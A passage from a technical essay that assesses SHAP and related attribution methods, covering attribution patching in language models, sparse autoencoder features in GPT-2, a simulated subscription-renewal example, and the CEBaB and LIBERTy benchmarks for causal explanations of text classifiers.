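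Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the effect of removing filters in another image network, using 100 photographs and the ten highest-scoring filters for each. The correlation was 0.79. Multiplying a filter's activation by its gradient gave a higher correlation, 0.92, which they attribute to the similarity between a gradient and the removal of one filter at a time. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the prediction.

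Researchers who study language models more often use attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching. Patching every component separately takes at least one run of the model for each, and *AtP* (2024) notes that there may be billions of them. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a straight-line approximation. If a component has the value $a$ in the main run and $a'$ in the other run, and $M$ is the output measure of interest, the estimated effect of the patch is

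$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every component, or for every connection between components. In circuits A and B the estimates are exact, because each output changes linearly when only one part varies. They are −1 for each part of A and −2 for each part of B, so attribution patching distinguishes the two circuits, whereas SHAP with the same baseline does not.

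The approximation fails when the output is nonlinear. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a network doubles its input and caps the result at 1. For an input of 1, the doubled value is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change to it doesn't affect the output and the gradient is 0. Attribution patching therefore estimates that replacing the value with 0 would have no effect, but the output would fall from 1 to 0.

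Curvature is common in real models. In a small language model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. They could still use the estimates to find the connections that earlier studies had judged important. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the estimates in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching.

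Zhang and Wang trace most of this error to curvature in the later parts of the network, not in the patched component, and correct for it with additional backward passes. On one task with an 8-billion-parameter model, their correction reduced the error from 20 to 3.5 percent. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80 percent of the error on GPT-2. But the estimate isn't always worth correcting. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn images and spoken or written commands into robot movements, and for one of them found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching.

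Researchers still use Shapley values to study a model's internals. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes a general framework in which the players are a network's units. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the players are a single attention head's query and key, which determine the words the head attends to, and its value, which determines the information it passes on. The method measures each coalition by running the head with the coalition's members taken from one prompt and the remaining players from another. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the method can calculate the Shapley values exactly.

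### Sparse autoencoder features

Before applying SHAP inside a language model, a researcher has to choose the players. Single neurons are an obvious choice, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. *LangFIR* gives the usual equations, which the next paragraph explains:

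$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token (a word or word fragment). In GPT-2 Small, this list has 768 numbers. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, and the decoder uses $f(x)$ to reconstruct $x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but also keeps most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. According to *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on controlling which language a model writes in, developers do this by either penalizing the size of the entries or keeping only the largest few. Each entry is a feature, and one feature might be active mainly in complaints about acting.

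Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that this shows when the feature is active but not what it does to the output. To find out, a researcher can set the feature to zero, pass the edited list through the decoder, and run the language model's later layers on the result.

### The test on film reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an existing sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed recorded the features at the last token of each sentence.

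They then trained two probes, which are separate classifiers that predict the label from the recorded features. The first was a logistic regression on all the features, with a penalty that gave zero weight to all but about 1,400 of them. It classified 76 percent of sentences correctly. The second was a small neural network with 32 hidden units, which classified 74 percent correctly. It used only the 116 features that had nonzero weight in the first probe and were active in at least 5 percent of a separate set of sentences. The main tests covered these 116 features for both probes.

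Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions. The SHAP scores are exact for the logistic regression. For the neural network, they used Deep SHAP, an approximation whose results can depend on how a network is built. They averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences and did the same for integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from its average.

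Causal effects were measured by changing one feature at a time inside GPT-2. Ablation set the feature to zero, and steering added an amount proportional to its usual activation. The effect was the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, measured by the difference between their logits. Because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, each edited run was compared with a run in which the activations were encoded and decoded without an edit.

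They reported two rank correlations, which measure whether two lists put the features in a similar order. The first compares the size of the scores with the size of the effects, and the second also takes their signs into account. These are the results for steering at the last token, with all 116 features:

| Probe and score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
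|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Logistic regression, the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A correlation of 0.256 or 0.279 means that one ranking accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in the other. SHAP was therefore a poor guide to which features mattered most, and it did not indicate the direction of a feature's effect.

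Even the modest positive results are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token instead of only the last, SHAP's correlation with size for the neural network fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant. When they repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. But samples of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and SHAP's average correlation with size across the draws was still 0.264 for the logistic regression and 0.189 for the neural network.

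The three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other than with the measured effects. For the neural network, the correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace a causal test. They are right, and the agreement is unsurprising here because all three methods explained the same probe. For the logistic regression, the methods agree perfectly because all three reduce to the same formula, so their agreement provides no evidence about GPT-2.

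### How averaging removed the direction

It is odd that the logistic regression's weights predicted direction fairly well when SHAP scores calculated from the same weights did not. The formula for the averaged scores explains this. For feature $j$ with weight $w_j$, the average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in the 2,000 explained sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance.

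Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the explained sentences. If its average in the background sentences happens to be 0.47, its score is 0.06. If the background average is 0.53, the score is −0.06, even though a higher activation raises the probe's output in both cases. The sign of the averaged score is therefore nearly random. Deep SHAP has the same problem, because swapping an explained sentence with a background sentence reverses the sign of every score.

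The size of an averaged score is less arbitrary because the weight multiplies chance differences, which tend to be larger for features that vary more. But this also suggests another explanation for part of the correlation with size. Steering pushed harder on features with larger usual activations, so these features could have larger scores and larger effects even if the scores did not reflect their importance to GPT-2.

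Scores for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed used ablation on 100 sentences to compare each sentence's own SHAP scores with the averaged ones. With the logistic regression, the correlation with direction among features active in the sentence was 0.144 for the sentence's own scores and −0.311 for the averaged scores. With the neural network, the correlations were 0.094 and −0.438. They see this as evidence that averaging destroys directional information. The formula supports them, but correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are weak, and most of the advantage comes from the averaged scores' negative correlations.

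For size, the sentence's own scores had no advantage once inactive features were excluded. They did much better with those features included, at 0.414 against −0.269 for the logistic regression, largely because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so a score can do well on such features just by reflecting which ones are active.

### Inserted and deleted words

A low correlation could mean either that SHAP's scores are wrong or that the test can't detect good ones. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences with known differences, 100 by deletion and 100 by insertion. For deletions, they took sentences containing exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and removed that word. For insertions, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to sentences with none of the listed words. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved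 in the expected direction for 77 percent of deletions and 70 percent of insertions, so the measure worked but was noisy.

They then tested whether the attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. For insertions, SHAP scores for the individual sentence reached 0.792, and the probe's weights reached 0.610. For deletions, the SHAP scores reached only 0.520, and the probe's weights 0.503.

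Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that attributions detect the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence, perhaps because a deletion causes small changes in many features. The experiment's design could explain some of the difference more simply. They recorded features at the last token, and the inserted word was always close to the end, whereas a deleted word could come from anywhere in the sentence. The averaged SHAP scores also reached 0.792 for insertions, although they are the same for every sentence and so can't reflect which word was inserted. The result may therefore show only that these insertions tend to change features with large scores in general.

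### Explaining a probe instead of the language model

The study's most important limitation is that it applied SHAP and the interventions to different functions. SHAP explained the probe, which predicts the review's label from the seventh-layer features. The interventions measured how GPT-2's later layers use the same features to predict the next word. A weak correlation could therefore mean that SHAP explained the probe badly, that the probe and GPT-2 use different features, or both.

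Suppose two features are always active together, and the probe uses only the first while GPT-2 uses only the second. SHAP gives all the credit to the first feature. But ablating that feature has no effect on GPT-2, while ablating the second does, so the SHAP scores would fail the causal test even though they describe the probe accurately. This could easily happen with a logistic regression whose penalty tends to make it keep one of two correlated features and drop the other.

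Dhamdhere and colleagues warned in 2018 that when someone builds a simple model alongside a network to explain it, a hidden unit's influence may differ between the two. This arrangement is still common. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for example, gives SHAP scores to a language model's attention heads, but the scores explain a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answers are correct.

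Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features matter to the language model and not only to the probe. It is a reasonable test of a practical procedure in which a researcher trains a probe, runs SHAP on it, and edits the features with the highest scores. Their results suggest that this procedure works poorly, but they don't show how well SHAP would work if it were applied to GPT-2 itself.

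A direct test would apply SHAP to the function computed by the later layers of GPT-2. The payoff would be the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" when some of the 116 features keep their values and the others take values from another sentence. Each payoff would require running the later layers, which is slower than running a probe but manageable for a model as small as GPT-2. The researcher could then compare the SHAP scores with ablation results, because both would describe the same function.

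The study is also a preprint that covers one small model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one task. The layer could be divided into features in many other ways, and the doubts about whether a network has a unique mechanism apply to these features too.

### Evidence from larger models

The closest comparison on larger models comes from Guo, Li and Chen's *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, another preprint from October 2026. They tested gradient attribution instead of SHAP, but applied it to the language model itself and compared it with predictions from linear probes. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on tasks such as naming capital cities and simple addition.

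For each feature, Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of an ablation from the model's gradient, as attribution patching does. Among ablations that had some effect, this estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. The probes' predictions had the right sign in only 17 to 35 percent. That is worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probes read only the last token, so they predicted no effect for features that were active only at earlier tokens. The main test by Xie and Al-Moubayed doesn't have this problem, because they recorded and steered features at the last token.

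The probes also greatly overestimated effects. For features chosen for their large probe weights, the weight was typically more than a hundred times the effect of a small steering change. The gradient matched the effects of small changes almost exactly, but it was also unreliable for large ones. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most estimates were wrong by more than half.

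In one example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top feature in a ranking based on how features vary with the model's answers barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient had predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it isn't independent evidence for the pattern.

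They also prove that recorded activations and outputs can't in general determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text produces only certain combinations of activations, and an edit can create one that isn't in the records. Two functions could agree on every recorded case and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. Training a probe on the records provides no information about that response, whereas the model's gradient does.

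These findings make it more likely that the correlation in the film-review study was weak largely because of the probe. They don't prove this, because the tasks and the attribution method were different, and Xie and Al-Moubayed did not use an attribution method to explain GPT-2 directly.

Even if SHAP scores computed through the language model predicted the effect of ablating each feature alone, a researcher would still have to find out how the features combine. For two features that both score 1, this means ablating each one separately and then both together, as with circuits A and B. The 116 features in the film-review study form 6,670 pairs, and features that work in groups of three or more would need further tests.

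## Customer renewals and restaurant reviews: causes outside the model

Many people who use SHAP want to learn about the world more than about the model. A company that trains a model to predict which customers will renew a subscription usually wants to know how to get more of them to renew. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, warn against using SHAP charts for this purpose. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, co-wrote the article, which is part of the SHAP library's documentation.

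### A simulated subscription business

Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers, so their code specifies the true effects. An XGBoost model predicts renewal from eight features: the discount offered, advertising spending on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, total interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. The model isn't given two other variables, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer encountered.

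The code sets the log odds of renewal, which is the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing. After some rearranging, the formula is

$$1.26N+0.56M+0.70E+0.35D-0.0175B+0.035C+0.105I+\frac{2.8}{U+1}-2.8+0.35\varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is product need, $M$ monthly usage, $E$ the economy, $D$ the discount as a fraction of the price, $B$ bugs encountered, $C$ sales calls, $I$ interactions, $U$ the time since the last upgrade and $\varepsilon$ random noise. Ad spending and bugs reported don't appear in the formula, so neither has any effect on renewal.

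SHAP ranks the discount, ad spending and bugs reported as the three most important features. A causal reading would be wrong about all three:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect according to SHAP | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Product need is hidden |
| Ad spending | None | Positive | It stands in for usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Product need is hidden |
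| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Interactions get part of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about right | No gap |

In the simulation, customers who need the product less get larger discounts. A customer whose need is −1 gets an average discount of 31 percent, and one whose need is +1 gets 19 percent. The larger discount adds only 0.04 to the first customer's log odds of renewing, while the lower need subtracts about 2.5. A model trained without data on product need will therefore predict, correctly, that customers with large discounts renew less often. That prediction helps a finance department forecast revenue, but a sales department that cut discounts because of it would lose customers.

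The number of bugs a customer reports also reflects how much they need the product. Of two customers who each run into four bugs, the one with a need of −1 reports one and the one with a need of +1 reports three. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely, but SHAP shows renewals rising with the number of reports.

Both causes of ad spending are in the data, so it is misleading for a different reason. The simulated company spends roughly in proportion to a customer's monthly usage and adds a fixed amount after a recent upgrade. Spending is above 1 only for customers with a recent upgrade, and below 1 it nearly equals monthly usage. The ad spending column therefore contains much of the information in the usage and upgrade columns, and XGBoost, which favours simple models, partly uses it in their place.

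More data could correct the error about ad spending but not the one about discounts. A model that reproduced the renewal probabilities exactly would ignore ad spending, which adds no information once usage and the last upgrade are known, but it would still predict fewer renewals at higher discounts. The discount error occurs because a relevant variable is missing, and the ad spending error occurs because the model doesn't reproduce the probabilities exactly. Each violates one of Cheng and colleagues' conditions, described earlier, for reading a model's inputs as direct causes. Changing SHAP's value function wouldn't correct either error, because both are in the XGBoost model that SHAP explains.

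A sales call raises the log odds by 0.035 directly and by another 0.105 through the interaction it adds. According to the code, it also raises product need by 0.1, which adds a further 0.126 to the log odds. When the model has both sales calls and interactions as features, SHAP attributes much of a call's effect to interactions and so understates the effect of the call. Dillon and colleagues trained a second model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values were closer to the true effect. This works because nothing else in the simulation influences the number of calls. The estimate of the economy's effect is about right because the economy is independent of all the other features, including the hidden ones.

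### What double machine learning can repair

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one feature after removing whatever the other features can predict. Suppose the feature of interest is $D$, the outcome is $Y$ and the other features are $W$. The analyst trains one model to predict $D$ from $W$ and another to predict $Y$ from $W$, then compares what is left over:

$$\tilde D=D-E[D\mid W],\qquad \tilde Y=Y-E[Y\mid W],\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{E[\tilde D\tilde Y]}{E[\tilde D^2]}.$$

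If $D$ affects $Y$, the unpredictable part of $D$ should go together with the unpredictable part of $Y$.

This works well for ad spending. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85). Once usage and the last upgrade are accounted for, the only variation left in ad spending comes from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99 that is unrelated to renewal.

For the discount, the same method estimates a large negative effect although the true one is positive. The leftover part of the discount still depends on product need, which isn't in $W$. In a linear model where need has the effect $\gamma$, the estimate approaches

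$$\theta+\gamma\,\frac{E[\tilde D\tilde N]}{E[\tilde D^2]},$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect and $\tilde N$ is the part of need that the other features can't predict. Discounts fall as need rises, so the second term is negative. As a rough guide, on the log-odds scale and without any control features, $\theta$ is 0.35 and the second term is about −8. Features such as monthly usage reveal something about need and make the bias smaller, but not small enough to correct the sign.

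Double machine learning can also remove part of the effect being estimated. If the analyst controls for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls, the estimate leaves out the part that works through interactions. Dillon and colleagues think that controlling for a feature is generally safer when its role is uncertain, because controlling for it wrongly tends to hide effects, whereas wrongly leaving it out tends to produce false ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but controlling for a common consequence of two variables can create an association between them where there was none.

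The company could settle the question by giving discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on how much a customer needs the product. If it can't run a full experiment, it might email some customers to encourage them to try a feature, introduce a change in one group before another, or compare customers just above and below a cutoff. Each of these provides some variation that doesn't depend on customers' needs.

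### How often researchers read the scores this way

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. They surveyed more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited either method. Of these, 150 had used one to explain a model, including 109 in leading journals. In 42 percent of the 150 (about 63 papers), the researchers drew conclusions about the data as well as the model. They typically claimed that a feature had a positive or negative relationship with the outcome, that one feature mattered more than another, or that certain features mattered most.

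Not all of these 63 papers made causal claims. Ragodos and colleagues asked whether researchers were inferring marginal effects, which describe how an outcome varies with a feature and are causal only under further assumptions. But some of their examples clearly go further. One paper claims that SHAP reveals what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advises managers to plan their services around those factors, which is sound only if the factors cause satisfaction. Another recommends a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

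The scores can be wrong even about marginal effects. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, then checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the signs of the effects, their ranking and the most important features. They typically didn't, and they did worse with more features. They failed even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, so confounding wasn't the cause. One reason, as in the recourse test described earlier, is that the sign of a SHAP score depends on whether the feature's value is above or below average.

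Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average improved the results, as did averaging explanations from several accurate models, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use the scores to suggest hypotheses about the data but need other methods to test them, which seems right given the renewal example.

### What a good meal does to a sentiment model

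Some questions ask how something in the world affects a model's output. A restaurant owner might ask how much higher a sentiment model would rate customers' reviews if the food were better. Food quality affects the rating through what customers write. The model reads only text, so answering the question requires the review that the same customer would have written after a better meal.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to write such reviews. They started with 2,299 real reviews and asked the workers to change one aspect of the experience (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Making the lobster terrible turns it into a two-star review. The collection has 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one. The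 measured effect of a change on a model is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original.

The same change can affect a model's predictions and people's ratings differently. Changing the service from bad to good raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the prediction of BERT, a language model trained on the task, by 1.42 stars. For food, the two effects were close, at 1.84 and 1.90 stars. A good explanation of BERT should report the 1.42-star effect for service, even though the model gives service too much weight.

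ConceptSHAP, the only SHAP-based method that Abraham and colleagues tested, treats the four aspects as players. It represents each aspect as a direction in the model's internal activations, learned from labelled reviews. To value a set of aspects, it keeps only the activations' components along the directions for those aspects, rebuilds full activations from them with a small trained network, and passes the result to the model's final layers. The original method scores each aspect's contribution to the model's accuracy, but Abraham and colleagues adapted it to score contributions to a single prediction.

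They compared each method's scores with the measured effects in three ways. These are the errors for BERT when predicting one to five stars, where lower is better:

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

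ConceptSHAP estimated the size of effects somewhat better than a random guess but did worse than one overall. It showed the same pattern on the three other models tested on five-star ratings. The simple baseline in the last row finds a real review with the aspects that the edited review should have, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. This baseline beat most of the dedicated explanation methods.

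Abraham and colleagues leave open why ConceptSHAP did poorly. Part of the reason may be that ConceptSHAP measures what praise for the food adds to a review's rating, while the edit measures what happens when that praise disappears, so the two have opposite signs. Reversing the sign of every score would only reduce the error in direction to 0.89, still much worse than the baseline's 0.61. ConceptSHAP also gives a single score for food, whether the edit deletes the praise or turns it into a complaint.

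The benchmark did not test LIME, or ordinary SHAP applied to words. Abraham and colleagues liken LIME to the S-Learner, which fits a simple model to the sentiment model's outputs using the four aspects as inputs. The S-Learner did fairly well, but this is little evidence about LIME, which scores words and has no labels for aspects.

### Texts generated from a known causal model

Human editors have to guess what a customer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by first writing down a causal model and then having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, produce the texts from it. One of its three datasets contains job applicants' personal statements. The causal model randomly generates an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other traits, with some traits influencing others. GPT-4o then writes the statement, guided by a randomly chosen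 persona and template.

To find the effect of gender, Toker and colleagues change it, recalculate the traits that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same persona and template. They keep the random draws the same and make the text generation deterministic, so the two statements differ only because of gender and its consequences. If changing gender changes education, the new statement reflects both changes, whereas a CEBaB edit would hold education fixed. The two benchmarks can therefore measure different effects for the same change, much as causal Shapley values differ from interventional SHAP by including indirect effects.

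The difference affected which methods did best. On CEBaB, asking a language model to edit the text had worked better than finding a similar real text, but on the new datasets it worked worse. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB made language models look more accurate than they were, because the models edit texts much as CEBaB's human editors did. The best method on the new datasets looked for similar texts, using a model trained on the task to judge similarity. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect.

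LIME was not among the eight methods tested. Toker and colleagues used ConceptSHAP only to rank concepts over a whole dataset, and only for models whose internals were available. In each of the two rankings they print, ConceptSHAP found one of the three most influential concepts. For a model that diagnoses diseases from forum posts, the top three were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, while ConceptSHAP listed dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. The best matching method found all three. Two rankings are too few to judge ConceptSHAP, but they are consistent with its weak results on CEBaB.

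The datasets also show that a model's response can differ considerably from the effect in the simulated world. In simulated interviews about workplace violence, changing a nurse's gender had a true effect of 1.271 on the outcome, but it moved GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.594 and Llama 3.1's by 0.227. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models to react less to demographic traits. The weak responses could also arise because neither model had been trained on the datasets. GPT-4o reacted too strongly to race, with a change of 0.724 compared with a true effect of 0.484.

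### Whether every explanation needs a causal model

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He sorts explanations into six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input. He then offers two theorems, that anyone who knows the true causal model can answer all six questions, and that anyone with a wrong causal model will answer at least one incorrectly.

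The second theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it follows almost immediately from Karimi's assumption that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. It also doesn't identify which question the wrong model will answer incorrectly. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether discounts make customers renew, but both have the same XGBoost model. At least one of them is wrong about customers, but they will still agree on what XGBoost predicts at a discount of 30 percent and which branches of its trees lead to that prediction. A wrong causal model of the world can therefore give correct answers to questions about the predictive model.

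Karimi argues in his proof that none of the six questions can be answered without causal information. On how a model turns inputs into outputs, he points out that hidden common causes can distort the association between the two. This is a real danger when some inputs are unrecorded. But, as Janzing and colleagues argued, anyone who can enter chosen values into the model can measure their effect directly. Product need can't distort that measurement, because it affects the prediction only through the eight features.

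Karimi's position is more convincing if "causal model" can refer to the predictive model's own workings. How an input affects the output and how the internal mechanisms work are both questions about interventions on that model. Karimi assigns both to the causal model of the predictor, and he describes research on networks' internal mechanisms as successful causal discovery. The questions are causal in that sense, but answering them doesn't require knowing what causes what among customers or patients.

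Some questions about individual decisions can be answered by running the model again, but others depend on causes outside it. A rejected loan applicant who asks whether a different entry on the form would have changed the decision needs only one more run. An applicant who asks whether to go back to university also needs to know how a degree would affect the other entries, because it takes years to complete and may change the applicant's salary as well as age. Karimi is right that explanations which treat such features as independent can give useless advice.

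He also calls the true causal model an ideal that people can rarely reach, and accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies. He writes that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do. This more modest claim fits the renewal example better than the theorem does, because only the sales department, not finance, needed a causal model of the customers.

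### Learning a causal graph from a model's outputs

When a model's inputs are photographs, the features people care about can be as hard to change as the food in a restaurant review. Removing snow from a photograph, for example, means altering thousands of pixels. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser proposed an alternative in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020). They label each input with features that people understand, add the model's prediction as another variable, and apply a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a graph of causes from statistical dependencies. Their method allows for hidden common causes, so it can distinguish some features that influence the prediction from others that are only associated with it.

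For example, suppose the wolf and husky classifier relies only on snow. In a collection of photographs, both animals appear with and without snow, but wolves appear in snow more often. The animal will then be associated with the prediction. However, wolves and huskies will get the same predictions among photographs with snow, and also among photographs without it, so the algorithm removes the link between animal and prediction. It keeps the link between snow and prediction because snow still makes a difference when the animal is the same. The prediction can't influence what is in the photograph, so the algorithm excludes arrows in that direction.

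This approach states its causal assumptions more openly than SHAP does, but they are demanding. Karimi notes that causal discovery needs large samples, often can't distinguish between several graphs that fit the data equally well, and usually assumes that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. A model that computes the exclusive or of two independent inputs, each true half the time, violates that last assumption. Changing either input always flips the output, yet neither input alone is associated with it. An algorithm that starts by testing pairs of variables would remove both inputs' links to the output and conclude that the inputs have no effect.

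Because the method uses only inputs and predictions, it would also draw the same graph for circuits A and B.
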